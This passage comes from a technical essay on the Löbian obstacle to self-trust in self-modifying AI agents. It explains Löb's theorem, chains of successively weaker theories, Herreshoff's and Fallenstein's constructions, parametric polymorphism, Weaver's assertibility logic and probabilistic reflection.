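Gödel's theorem explains why A1 gets stuck on the wrong pairs. Löb's theorem extends this to every statement X. If a theory T, such as Peano arithmetic, proves □X → X, then T also proves X. A1 can therefore prove "if A0 has proved X, then X is true" only when A1 could prove X without A0's help.

The proof relies on three facts about provability:

- **(a)** If T proves X, then T proves □X. A program can check any proof line by line, and T is strong enough to reproduce the check.
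- **(b)** T proves □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y). Anyone with a proof of "if X, then Y" and a proof of X can join them to make a proof of Y.
- **(c)** T proves □X → □□X. This is fact (a) again, now as a theorem of T.

It also needs a sentence that refers to itself. For any X, logicians can construct a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → X). In words, L is the sentence "If this sentence is provable, then X". Its construction is similar to that of a program that prints its own code.

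Now suppose that T proves □X → X. Every statement in the table is then a theorem of T.

| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □X → X | This is the assumption: if X is provable, X is true. |
| 2 | L → (□L → X) | This is one half of the definition of L. |
| 3 | □(L → (□L → X)) | T proves line 2, so by (a) it proves that line 2 is provable. |
| 4 | □L → □(□L → X) | By (b), a proof of L would combine with line 2 to give a proof of "if L is provable, then X". |
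| 5 | □(□L → X) → (□□L → □X) | This is (b) again, with □L in place of X and X in place of Y. |
| 6 | □L → □□L | By (c), if L is provable, then T can prove that it is. |
| 7 | □L → □X | Lines 4, 5 and 6 together turn a proof of L into a proof of X. |
| 8 | □L → X | By line 7, a proof of L gives a proof of X, and by line 1 that makes X true. |
| 9 | L | Line 8 is exactly what L states, so the other half of the definition gives L. |
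| 10 | □L | T has now proved L, so by (a) it proves that L is provable. |
| 11 | X | Lines 8 and 10 give X. |

Lines 2 to 7 hold for any statement X, true or false. The argument uses the assumption only at line 8, where it infers "X" from "X is provable", the same inference as in A1's step 3.

Suppose A1 could prove step 3 for the pair 3 and 5. Then L would be the sentence "If this sentence is provable, then 3 and 5 are a correct pair", and the table would give a proof in Peano arithmetic that the pair is correct. Peano arithmetic also proves that the pair is wrong, so it would be inconsistent.

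### Why A1 cannot simply assume soundness

If A1 can't prove step 3, its designers might try adding it as an axiom. They believe that Peano arithmetic is sound, and presumably relied on that belief when they built A1. But adding the soundness schema for Peano arithmetic gives A1 a new, stronger theory, and the schema covers only the old one. To trust a successor that uses the new theory, A1 would need a theory that contains its own soundness schema.

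Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, note that one can construct such a theory with the same kind of self-reference that produces L. But the theory is inconsistent. The schema has an instance for every statement, including the false statement 0 = 1, so the theory proves "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1". By Löb's theorem, it then proves 0 = 1.

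An inconsistent theory proves everything, so A0 might now find a proof of C(3, 5) before a proof of C(2, 6) and write the wrong pair. A1 could approve A0, but it could also approve a program that always writes 3 and 5. No consistent theory of this strength can prove every instance of its own soundness schema, so designers can't give A1 complete trust in its own mathematics without making its approval worthless.

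### Reading the successor's code

A1 can read every line of A0's code and knows exactly which theory A0 uses and how A0 checks a proof, so A1's difficulty doesn't come from knowing too little about A0. Fallenstein and Soares make this especially clear by deriving the obstacle a second time, for a more flexible kind of agent.

Their agent has a fallback policy, which gives a safe default action for every observation, and a "suggester", which looks for a better action. The designers don't have to trust the suggester, which can be any program that proposes an action along with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the fallback's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the fallback action, which in the register example would be to leave the registers alone.

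The designers can give a short argument that this agent always does at least as well as its fallback. It either takes the fallback action or has a valid proof that its action is at least as good, and the designers believe whatever the theory proves.

Now suppose the agent wants to replace itself with a new version that has a better suggester but the same design and theory. It can assume that the new fallback policy is no worse than the old one. So it would be enough to prove that the new version always does at least as well as its own fallback, and the agent tries to repeat its designers' argument. Let φ(o, a) mean that after observation o, action a is at least as good as the fallback action. By inspecting the new version's source code, the agent can prove:

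For every observation o, the new version either takes the fallback action or takes an action a for which □φ(o, a).

The agent still needs to get from □φ(o, a), the claim that φ(o, a) is provable, to φ(o, a) itself. Knowing more about the code doesn't help, because the agent needs to know that the theory in which the new version finds its proofs is sound. The designers could use their own belief that it is sound, but the agent can't derive that belief from the theory itself.

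If the designers added this step to the theory, then by Löb's theorem it would prove φ(o, a) for every observation and every action. That is, it would prove that no action is worse than the fallback, or as Fallenstein and Soares put it, that the fallback is "the worst of all possible policies". In the register example, it would prove that writing 3 and 5 is at least as good as leaving the registers unchanged.

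In this case, the new version has the same goal as the old one and is equally transparent, both to people and to the agent that wants to build it. People who trust the theory also have a guarantee that the new version is safe. But the agent cannot derive that guarantee itself, so a check that relies on the agent's own proofs will reject the rewrite.

Fallenstein and Soares found that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine has the same difficulty, since it cannot prove the consistency of a new machine that uses the same theory. A stranger difficulty arises because a Gödel machine has to prove that a rewrite is strictly better than carrying on as it is. The machine can't prove that its own theory is consistent, so it can't rule out that its unchanged future self would accept an invalid proof and happen to adopt the best possible policy. It therefore can't prove that the rewrite is better. This seriously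 weakens Schmidhuber's argument that a proof about the first rewrite already accounts for all later ones, because the machine may be unable to find such a proof.

### The requirements behind the obstacle

The obstacle depends on the Vingean principle, which says that A1 must approve A0 without working out what A0 will do. The article *Vingean reflection* illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its programmers decided to run it without knowing which moves it would make or how Kasparov would answer them. They knew how it searched through possible continuations of a game, which gave them excellent grounds, though not a proof, for believing that it would try to win and be good at it.

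In a formal system, the Vingean principle restricts how A1 may reason about A0's actions. A1 can prove things about every pair that A0 might write, but its argument may not depend on knowing which pair that will be. Without the restriction, A1 could solve the puzzle first, find that A0 will write 2 and 6, and check the answer. If A0 considers only proofs of up to a million symbols, A1 could also, in principle, go through all of them and confirm that none leads to a wrong pair. But then A1 would have done all of A0's work before building it. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Fallenstein and Soares on the case they cared about most, in which an agent has to reason reliably about later versions of itself that are far more intelligent. Such an agent couldn't do its successor's work in advance.

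The tiling principle is that an agent should be able to approve successors that share its design, including its theory. Without tiling, designers would have little reason to expect the properties they chose to last. But tiling doesn't make a design good, since a bad goal could tile as well as a good one.

The principle also matters for minor changes. Fallenstein and Soares expect a self-improving agent to leave most of its architecture alone most of the time. If A1 can approve A0 only when A0 uses a weaker theory, then even a small change, such as a faster sorting routine, requires A0 to reason with weaker mathematics than A1 does.

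The last requirement, the naturalistic principle, is that A1 can't use an easier rule for changes to itself. An agent that reasons by proof could avoid the obstacle by dropping any one requirement. It could predict A0's actions in detail, accept a weaker successor, or use a separate rule for changing itself. But to meet all three, as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted, A1 needs the soundness schema for its own theory.

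The same reasoning applies to an agent that never rewrites itself. Fallenstein and Soares treat leaving one's code unchanged as no different in principle from modifying it, since both choices determine which program will act next. A participant in the 2013 discussion of the tiling paper described offering an agent $10 to kill itself. Suppose the register agent gets this offer today and would otherwise solve the puzzle tomorrow for $20. It can prove that accepting earns it $10. But unless it works out tomorrow's answer now, it can't prove that its future self will earn anything, or even that it won't lose $1,000. If it acts only on what it can prove, it takes the $10.

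### A chain of weaker theories

A1 can trust A0 if A1 has a stronger theory. Let PA be Peano arithmetic, and let PA+1 be PA with its soundness schema added. The schema has to cover infinitely many cases at once, because A0 might write any pair, so it takes the following form for every property φ:

for every number n, if PA proves φ(n), then φ(n).

Let PA+2 be PA+1 with the soundness schema for PA+1 added in the same way. An agent A2 that reasons in PA+2 can build A1, which reasons in PA+1, and A1 can build A0, which reasons in PA. Both A2 and A1 can now take step 3, because A2 has the soundness schema for A1's theory among its axioms, and A1 has the schema for A0's. Löb's theorem doesn't prevent this, since neither PA+2 nor PA+1 includes its own soundness schema.

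But A0 can't approve another agent that uses PA, so its successor would need a theory weaker than PA. Fallenstein and Soares give a longer chain that starts from ZFC, the set theory usually used as the foundation of mathematics. An agent that begins seven steps above ZFC can rewrite itself seven times, after which the same argument can't justify another rewrite.

The successor A0's theory has to be weaker than A1's. If A0's theory proves a statement X, A1 can check the proof and use the schema to conclude X, so A1's theory proves everything that A0's does. A1's theory also proves that A0's theory is consistent, which A0's theory can't prove.

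Designers can't avoid the countdown by starting from infinity either. PA+ω is the theory that combines PA+1, PA+2, PA+3 and so on without end. An agent that uses PA+ω can trust a successor that uses any one of these theories. But it has to choose one, such as PA+1,000,000, and that successor can begin a chain of at most a million further rewrites. There are infinitely many levels above PA+ω, but they are well-ordered, which means that every descending sequence ends. So a chain of theories built up this way always runs out, though logicians have found more unusual sequences that don't.

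This may not matter much in practice, because designers could start the agent at PA+10¹⁰⁰. Even if it used up one level every microsecond, the levels would last about 10⁹⁴ seconds, vastly longer than the present age of the universe. A more important drawback is that the agent can never approve a successor whose mathematics is as strong as its own or stronger. If it learned of a useful new axiom, it could use this method to justify passing the axiom on only if its own theory was already strong enough to prove the new theory sound.

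### What a successor can no longer prove

A theorem about Goodstein sequences shows what is lost in going from PA+1 to PA. Such a sequence starts with a whole number written using powers of 2, with any exponents also written this way. The first step replaces every 2 with a 3 and subtracts 1. The next step writes the result using powers of 3 in the same way, replaces every 3 with a 4 and subtracts 1. The sequence continues like this, with the base rising by 1 at each step.

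Starting from 3, which is 2 + 1, the sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. Starting from 4, the sequence grows. Since 4 is 2², the next number is 3³ − 1 = 26. This equals 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2, so the one after that is 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 2 − 1 = 41, followed by 60 and 83. The numbers keep growing for an extremely long time, but the sequence eventually falls to 0, after a number of steps that has more than 121 million digits.

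Reuben Goodstein proved in 1944 that every such sequence reaches 0. In 1982, Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA can't prove this theorem, assuming that PA is consistent. Yet PA can prove each individual case, for example that the sequence from 3 ends. It can even prove that such a proof exists for every starting number. It can't conclude from this that every sequence ends, because that would mean accepting the proofs' conclusions without going through the proofs one by one. PA+1 has the missing axiom, that if PA proves for every n that the sequence from n ends, then every sequence ends.

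Suppose a customer offers A1 and A0 a contract to run a program that calculates Goodstein sequences on a computer with unlimited time and memory. The customer will choose the starting number later, and there is a large penalty if the program runs forever. A1, which uses PA+1, can prove that the program will finish for every starting number, so it can accept. A0 can prove this for any number the customer has already named, but not for all numbers in advance, so it has to decline.

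A0 might be far more useful than A1 despite being mathematically weaker. Few jobs depend on Goodstein's theorem, and A0 could run on a faster computer, have a better method for finding proofs, or know more about the world. But if the design requires every improvement to come with a loss of mathematical strength, it is a poor model of how an agent should improve itself.

### People have the same limit

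People can't prove that their own reasoning is sound either, but they build reliable aircraft, trust colleagues as clever as themselves, and make plans that depend on their own future decisions. Like Steinhardt, some readers of the 2013 draft therefore doubted that the obstacle would matter for AI. One pointed out that people can adopt better mental habits, or improve a computer they use to think, without being hindered by Löb's theorem.

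Many of these successes don't involve the obstacle. An aircraft's control system is much simpler than the engineers who design it, and they don't have to trust any theorems it proves. Trust in colleagues and in one's own future decisions is a closer comparison.

Yudkowsky replied that people don't meet the Löbian obstacle because they can't read their own source code. If they could, he said, they would be confused by it rather than alarmed about Löb's theorem. Nobody knows the exact conditions under which a person comes to believe something. Formal agents meet the obstacle because they are simple enough for someone to state precisely what they will believe. He thought human mathematicians may reason more powerfully than any of these formal theories, but nobody knows how their reasoning works, how it might go wrong, or what would happen if somebody edited their brain circuits.

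According to a second reply in the same discussion, evolution had to produce minds that could plan and predict their own behaviour, but not with extreme reliability. It never had to produce a mind that could keep its goal through a very large number of deliberate changes to itself. Copying the human kind of self-trust might therefore give an AI no more than human reliability.

Both replies are reasonable, but they involve large concessions. People can rely on their own future judgement without proving it sound, so the obstacle can't be a limit on intelligence in general. Demski and colleagues describe it as a problem for logical agents, which have to prove that their actions meet some criterion. But people don't have an exact account of their own kind of trust that designers could build into an agent and analyse. The need for one becomes more urgent as the number of rewrites grows, since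 ordinary human judgement might be good enough for a few rewrites but not for Fallenstein's billions.

Fallenstein and Soares accept that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world. They defend its use here partly because it suits source code, and they expect self-improving AIs to use some formal logic whenever they want to be very confident about a later version's code. Their expectation seems more plausible now that AI can verify whole software libraries. But the obstacle would affect such an AI only where the later version's safety depends on the truth of what that version proves. An agent can verify that the lift's new program tests the doors before every motor command without trusting any proof the program might find, so it can verify that property even in a successor that reasons as strongly as it does.

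## Attempts to get round the Löbian obstacle within logic

A chain of successors that starts at PA+10¹⁰⁰ would outlast any real agent, but each successor would still have weaker mathematics than the one before. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 tiling paper therefore presents three ways to continue the chain forever, all with awkward side effects. Later researchers tried to remove the side effects or to change the logic itself.

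### Four requirements

The paper asks four things of an agent that reasons by proof:

- **Indefinite tiling.** The agent can approve a successor, which can approve another, and so on without end, and their mathematical strength never falls below a fixed level.
- **Coherent general beliefs.** If the agent knows that it can prove a statement about each number separately, it should accept that the statement holds for all numbers. Peano arithmetic (PA) fails this test on Goodstein's theorem.
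- **Trust in its own code.** If the agent can show that its own code would find a proof of X, it should be able to act on X without running the search.
- **Equal trust in outside provers.** If another program uses the same theory and reports that it has proved X, that should count for as much as the agent's own proof.

Weaver illustrates the last two in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. A proof of X may be astronomically long even though a short proof shows that it exists, so the agent knows it could prove X but can't act on X. Or the agent may build an assistant to prove theorems for it. When the assistant reports a theorem, the agent still has to fetch the whole proof and check every line, although it already knows the check will succeed.

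Weaver also shows that no consistent theory as strong as PA can fully meet the second requirement. Such a theory can prove that, for every number g, it can prove "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1". If g encodes no such proof, a calculation can confirm this. If g does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. A theory that fully met the second requirement would conclude that no number encodes a proof of 0 = 1, and so would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

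### Herreshoff's endless chain

Marcello Herreshoff's idea was to number the theories upwards. The first agent uses a theory T₀ that includes the soundness schema for T₁, its successor uses T₁, which includes the schema for T₂, and so on. Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* writes up a proof by Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein that exactly one sequence of theories fits a definition of this kind, even though it looks circular because the definition of each theory refers to the next one.

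In this simple form, all the theories are inconsistent. Suppose PA proved that they all prove 0 = 1. Each Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ would prove that Tₙ₊₁ proves 0 = 1, and by the soundness schema Tₙ would then prove 0 = 1 itself. This argument can be carried out in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that all the theories are inconsistent, then they are". By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that they are all inconsistent, and this is true because PA proves only truths.

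Herreshoff added a condition to prevent this. Let ψ(n) be the statement that the number n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in the set theory ZFC. Then define

Tₙ = PA + "if ψ(n), then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true",

with a separate axiom for each statement that Tₙ₊₁ might prove. If ZFC is consistent, PA can prove ψ(0), ψ(1), ψ(2) and so on, by examining each number. An agent that uses T₅ can examine the number 5, find that it encodes no such proof, and trust a successor that uses T₆. But PA can't prove that ψ(n) holds for every n, because that would amount to proving ZFC consistent. The argument that made the simple chain inconsistent needs PA to establish the trust at every link, so it no longer works.

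One can also prove that the new theories are consistent if ZFC is. Suppose that ZFC is inconsistent and that 3 is the smallest number that encodes a proof of 0 = 1. Then ψ(3) is false, so the extra axioms of T₃ have no effect and T₃ is equivalent to PA. T₂ is PA with the soundness schema for PA, which is PA+1. Likewise, T₁ is PA+2 and T₀ is PA+3. ZFC can prove that PA+3 is consistent, and the same reasoning works for any other number. So ZFC proves that if ZFC is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent. Equivalently, it proves that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZFC is consistent.

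Suppose T₀ really were inconsistent. ZFC could then verify the contradiction in T₀ and so prove its own consistency, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. So if ZFC is consistent, T₀ is too, and so are the later theories, since T₀ proves everything they do.

### Why these agents believe that set theory is inconsistent

Consistent theories can still prove falsehoods, and Herreshoff's do. Let F be the statement that ψ(n) is false for some n, which means that ZFC is inconsistent. Suppose PA proved that every theory in the chain proves F. Then any Tₙ could reason as follows:

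1. If ψ(n) is true, then whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. Tₙ₊₁ proves F, so F is true.
2. If ψ(n) is false, then F is true by definition.

Either way, Tₙ proves F, so by Löb's theorem, as before, every theory in the chain proves F. Each agent can check any particular number and confirm that it does not encode a contradiction in ZFC, yet the agent remains convinced that some number does.

This could cost an agent money. Suppose a customer offers $20 to run a program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC, with a $1,000 penalty if the program runs forever. Any agent in the chain can prove that the search will end, so it accepts the offer.

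A related fault affects more ordinary goals. Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent whose goal is that somebody presses a button, no matter when. At each step it can press the button or wait, and if it waits, it faces the same choice at the next step, with the same code. It reasons that its later self will either press the button or have a proof that the button will get pressed. Waiting therefore seems fine, so it waits at every step and never presses the button, which they call the procrastination paradox. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems*, a summary of a MIRI workshop, confirms that Herreshoff's agents fall into it, because each one trusts the next to get the button pressed.

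An agent that uses plain ZFC avoids the paradox because it can't prove that its later self will press the button, so it presses the button now. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle gives some protection, and that any repair has to avoid bringing the paradox back.

### Trusting successors only about what will never happen

Paul Christiano and Fallenstein found a sound version of the chain at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, replaces the soundness schema with a single weaker axiom:

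Tₙ = PA + "if ψ(n), then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

Much the same argument shows that these theories are consistent if ZFC is. They are therefore also sound, since the only axiom each one adds to PA is true.

An agent that knows its successor's theory is consistent can trust the successor's proofs of statements of the form "no number has property P", where a calculation can tell whether a given number has P. If such a statement were false, some number would have P, and the successor's theory could prove this by doing the calculation, since every theory in the chain contains PA. The theory would then be inconsistent if it also proved that no number has P. The agent can therefore trust a proof that "the motor never starts with the doors open", provided that a calculation can settle whether this happens by any given time. Fallenstein's example is "do not destroy the world".

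The same reasoning doesn't support claims that something exists or will eventually happen. The false statement F and "somebody will press the button" are both claims of this kind, so this version avoids both faults. But an agent whose goal is to get something done can't use this version as it stands.

Fallenstein and Soares show how to extend it to an agent that maximises reward, if the rewards are computable and later rewards count for less. To compare a new action with a safe fallback, the agent cuts off each sequence of rewards at some point. It assumes that the new action earns the maximum after its cut-off and the fallback earns nothing after its own. The new action is at least as good overall if and only if it is at least as good in this generous comparison for every choice of cut-offs. Each comparison is a finite calculation, so the agent only has to show that none of them fails.

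For example, suppose the weights on successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The new action earns 0.4 at every step, the fallback earns 0.5, and the maximum possible at any step is 1. After four steps, the new action has 0.375 and could gain at most 0.0625 more, for a total of 0.4375. The fallback already has about 0.469, so the comparison fails, which shows that the new action is worse.

Each successor still loses a little mathematical strength, as in the finite chains. But Fallenstein shows that from some point on, all the theories have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a standard measure of a theory's strength, because these ordinals can't decrease forever.

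A theorem at the start of *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) rules out combining this soundness with Herreshoff's complete trust. A theory is 2-consistent, roughly, if it proves no false statement of the form "there is an x such that, for every y, a certain calculation succeeds". The theorem states that no program can list an endless sequence of sufficiently strong 2-consistent theories that each prove the next one 2-consistent. Every sound theory is 2-consistent, and complete trust would include trust in the successor's 2-consistency, so any chain of complete trust that a program can generate must include theories that prove falsehoods.

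### Safe for κ steps

Fallenstein's other proposal, parametric polymorphism, lets every agent use the same theory. It adds a symbol κ to PA, which stands for a whole number that the theory never specifies. It also adds an axiom for each statement X(κ):

if κ > 0 and this theory proves X(κ), then X(κ − 1) is true.

The agent may act only after proving that its action keeps the goal from being violated for the next κ steps. Suppose the lift's controller wants to hand over at step 1 to a successor that has the same theory and rule. It can reason as follows:

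1. Whatever the successor does at step 1, it will first prove that the lift is then safe for κ steps, up to step κ + 1.
2. By the new axiom, the lift is in fact safe for κ − 1 steps after step 1, up to step κ.
3. The controller checks for itself that the lift is safe until the handover.
4. So the lift is safe up to step κ, which is all that the controller's rule requires.

If κ is 100, the controller needs safety up to step 100. The successor proves safety up to step 101, but the controller believes this only up to step 100. Each generation loses one step of trust, but it also starts one step later, so the process can continue forever.

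People outside the system can see by induction that the theory is sound. When κ is 0, the new axioms have no effect, so all the theorems are true. When κ is 1, the axioms add only that the theorems hold for κ = 0, which is correct, so all the theorems are true again. The same argument works for every larger number. So if the agent proves that an action is safe for κ steps, the action is safe for any number of steps, and the designers can conclude that it is safe forever.

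The agent can't draw this conclusion, or even prove that κ is greater than 0. If it could, the new axiom for "0 = 1" would let it prove its own theory consistent, so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem the theory would be inconsistent. The agent thus works to keep the world safe until a deadline that, as far as it can prove, may be now. Its successor does the same with a deadline one step later. The agent behaves as its designers wanted, but its reasoning is odd, and its stated reasons don't explain why its behaviour is good.

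This ignorance also protects the agent from the procrastination paradox. If its goal is that somebody presses the button within κ steps, waiting is acceptable only if κ is greater than 0. The agent can't prove that, so it presses the button.

In 2015, Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a variant called model polymorphism in HOL, a system for writing and checking formal proofs. In the grant-maker Open Philanthropy's *consolidated public reviews* of MIRI's research, an outside reviewer thought this was the first general-purpose system of its kind to support reasoning about programs that check proofs about programs that check proofs, to any depth. The depth depends on how large an "inaccessible cardinal" one assumes, an infinite size so great that ZFC can't prove it exists. The prototype showed that the idea could run on a computer, given these extra assumptions about infinity.

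### A separate rule for changing oneself

The tiling paper's third way round the obstacle gives up the naturalistic principle and lets an agent change itself after proving only that the new version will follow the same rules. The agent must still prove, in a theory the designers believe, that each outside action achieves the goal, so the designers can trust every version. The theory also doesn't get weaker from one version to the next.

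In the register example, A1 could rewrite itself as A0, but it couldn't start A0 on another computer, even though the two programs would do the same thing. The rule also can't guarantee by itself that the registers ever get filled, because a version that only rewrites itself never takes an unproved outside action and so follows the rule.

### Acting on what is assertible

Weaver keeps the limits on the agent's beliefs and changes what the agent may act on. He calls a statement "assertible" if there is a perfect rational justification for asserting it. His theory can infer from A that A is assertible, but it has no general rule for the reverse inference. The logic is also intuitionistic, so it doesn't assume that every statement about assertibility is either true or false.

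With these restrictions, the theory can consistently prove that all its own theorems are assertible. Weaver then adds a "box rule", under which the statement that A is assertible permits any action that A itself would permit. An agent that learns that its assistant has proved A can therefore act immediately. An agent that knows it can prove a statement for each number separately can also act as though it had proved the statement for all numbers. Weaver proves that the rule is safe in one respect. If the original theory is sound, the extended theory never proves that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible, or that its assertibility is itself assertible, and so on.

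This works well for an assistant that only proves theorems, but not for a successor that acts for itself. If the successor also acts under the box rule, each of its judgements may rest on any number of layers of "it is assertible that", and the first agent can't determine in advance how many. Weaver suggests forbidding the successor to act or, for self-modification, restricting which code the agent may rewrite. Engineers can restrict the code, and many would want to anyway, but the agent then couldn't rewrite the parts that make its decisions.

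Weaver also sketches a solution for successors that do act. The first agent may act if it proves that success is assertible through κ₁ layers, the second through κ₂ layers, and so on, where each κ is one more than the next. No ordinary whole numbers fit this description, because you can't keep subtracting 1 forever. But any proof uses only finitely many κs, and ordinary numbers fit any finite part of the list, so no contradiction arises. This makes the chain of agents endless, but the agents no longer follow the box rule unless one adds still stranger numbers of layers. He calls the approach "admittedly nonstandard" and doubts that the problem has a standard solution as currently posed.

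### Giving up one of Löb's assumptions

Löb's theorem depends on the principle that if X is provable, then it is provable that X is provable. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) uses knowledge and belief instead of proof and drops the corresponding assumption, so an agent can know something without knowing that it knows it. The agent believes a statement only if it considers it possible that it knows the statement. The usual proof of Löb's theorem then fails.

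This plausibly describes people, but it doesn't help an agent that relies on formal proof, because the corresponding fact about provability in PA is a theorem, which nobody can choose to drop. Ahrenbach also doesn't consider successors.

A more basic difficulty is that Ahrenbach's logics avoid Löb's theorem but become inconsistent once somebody adds the sentence "The agent does not know this sentence." The logics are meant for agents that can reason about self-referential sentences like this one. They also keep the rules that whatever an agent knows is true, and that the agent knows whatever the logic proves. If the agent knew this sentence, the sentence would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know it, which is what the sentence states. The logic has now proved the sentence, so the agent does know it, which is a contradiction. This old paradox, usually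 called the knower, never uses the assumption that Ahrenbach drops.

An agent might instead give up some knowledge of its own code. Alexander (2020) proves in *Self-referential theories* that a theory with some mild axioms can't be true if it also states both that it is true and exactly which program generates it. Some families of theories narrowly avoid this result. But it would be strange to make an agent trust itself by hiding from it which program it is, when it was designed so that everyone could read its code.

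### What remains unmet

The table compares the repairs on the tiling paper's four requirements. The second column uses a weaker version of coherent general beliefs, because Weaver showed that the strict version is impossible.

| Repair | Indefinite tiling | Coherent general beliefs | Trust in its own code | Equal trust in outside provers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Herreshoff's chain | Yes, but with false beliefs | No | No, only in the next theory | Only if they use a later theory |
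| Fallenstein's sound chain | Yes, for "never" goals | No | No, only in the next theory | Only if they use a later theory, and only on "never" claims |
| Parametric polymorphism, including the HOL version | Yes, for goals up to step κ | Only if κ > 0, which it can't prove | For later decisions, not the present one | For later decisions, not the present one |
| Separate rule for self-change | Yes, by rewriting itself | No | It approves later versions without accepting their theorems | No |
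| Weaver's box rule | Only with the κ₁, κ₂, … chain, which drops the rule | In what it does, not in what it believes | In what it does | For theorems they report, not decisions they make |
| Ahrenbach's logics | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied | Not studied |

Indefinite tiling is the only requirement that several repairs meet, and they meet it with restrictions. The workshop summary describes simple situations that show how much is still missing. In either chain, an agent that uses T₅ can't trust a program that uses T₅, even its own unchanged code. It therefore has a reason to switch to T₆ whenever it examines itself, although nothing is wrong with its current code. Parametric polymorphism lets an agent leave its code alone, but Yudkowsky thought this went against the spirit of the test, because the agent's only reason to trust its later self is that it exists later, so the passing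 of time takes the place of a rewrite.

In another case, an agent proves a difficult statement and writes it in a notebook because its memory is full. When it reads the entry a week later, it can work out that it must have proved the statement, but most of these agents can't conclude that the statement is true. Weaver's rule solves this by letting the agent act on the entry anyway.

The rule doesn't help an agent that faces a hard decision and sees an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. The agent knows that its copy takes only actions it has proved safe, and copying the choice would save a lot of work, but none of the repairs allows this. A commenter on the summary thought the refusal might be right. If a reliable predictor told the agent that it was about to take a certain action, and the agent treated its own future choice as evidence of safety, it would take the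 action and the prediction would come true, whatever the action was. The commenter wanted some version of the agent to have checked every decision. The summary's author then limited the problem to a copy that had worked out the answer for itself. An agent that met all four requirements would therefore have to know where its evidence came from, as well as trust whoever supplied it.

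## Does reasoning in probabilities remove the obstacle?

The register agent A1 doesn't need to be certain that its successor A0 will write a correct pair, since at these stakes a chance above about 98 per cent is enough. So A1 could replace the step it couldn't prove, "if A0 has proved it, it is true", with "if A0 is 99 per cent sure of it, it is about 99 per cent likely to be true". It would then expect to make at least 0.99 × $20 − 0.01 × $1,000 = $9.80. Löb's theorem does not rule out this weaker trust, but it has been hard to design an agent that has it for good reasons.

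### Knowing one's own probabilities almost exactly

To trust its own later judgements, an agent must be able to reason about the probabilities it assigns, and this brings back self-reference. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%". If an agent assigns it less than 30 per cent, the statement is true, and an agent that knows its own probabilities perfectly can see this and should assign it 100 per cent. If the agent assigns it 30 per cent or more, the statement is false and should get 0. An agent with perfect knowledge of its own probabilities therefore can't settle on any number.

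Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced it. Their system P assigns a probability to every statement in its language, including statements about P. It obeys a reflection principle, which holds for every statement φ and all numbers a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

The system is certain that the probability it assigns to a sentence lies within any range around the true value, however narrow, but it may be unsure of the exact value. It can therefore give W a probability of exactly 30 per cent. It is certain that this probability lies between 29.99 and 30.01 per cent. Within that range, it thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the value is slightly under 30, which would make W true, and a 70 per cent chance that it isn't, so 30 per cent is the right probability for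 W. MIRI described the result as a loophole in Alfred Tarski's theorem of 1936, which shows that no sufficiently strong, consistent theory can define truth for its own language.

The proof did not yet provide a tiling agent. Yudkowsky pointed out that it shows only that such a system exists, not how to compute its probabilities, and that nobody had worked through how a self-modifying agent would use the system.

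A commenter on Yudkowsky's post found a further problem. Let G be the sentence "I give G a probability below 10 per cent", and suppose the agent gives G exactly 10 per cent. Option A pays $10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, so it seems worth about $9. Option B always pays $5. But the reflection principle doesn't restrict the agent's beliefs conditional on an action it is certain not to take. The agent can consistently be certain that it will choose B and believe that if it chose A, G would probably be true. That belief makes A seem worth less than $5, so the agent takes B and never discovers its mistake.

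### Where the proof of Löb's theorem breaks

Stuart Armstrong observed in April 2013 that Löb's theorem does not carry over to probabilistic reasoning, and Demski and colleagues later built on this point. In the probabilistic version, □X means "I give X a probability of at least 90 per cent" instead of "X is provable". The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence L, and it needs the fact that if L is provable, then it is provable that L is provable. The probabilistic proof would likewise need a system that gives L at least 90 per cent to be certain that it does. But the reflection principle makes the system certain only that the probability is above 89.99 per cent, or above any other number below 90. The proof fails because L mentions exactly 90 per cent.

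Armstrong gave a counterexample that rules out any other proof of Löb's theorem for this system. The system can prove that 0 = 1 is false, and can therefore prove that it gives 0 = 1 a probability far below 90 per cent. So it can prove "if the system gives 0 = 1 a probability of at least 90 per cent, then 0 = 1", because the first half is false. If Löb's theorem applied, the system would also have to prove 0 = 1, and it doesn't. This argument doesn't work for Peano arithmetic, which can't prove that it never proves 0 = 1.

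*Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* concludes that probabilistic self-trust faces no Löbian obstacle. But the post adds that some results on how programs can cooperate by reasoning about each other's proofs depend on Löb's theorem and don't carry over directly.

But the absence of an obstacle does not by itself justify trust. The system can prove the statement about 0 = 1 because it never assigns 0 = 1 significant probability. That doesn't help A1 with statements about which A0 might be confident but wrong.

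### What a logical inductor expects of its later beliefs

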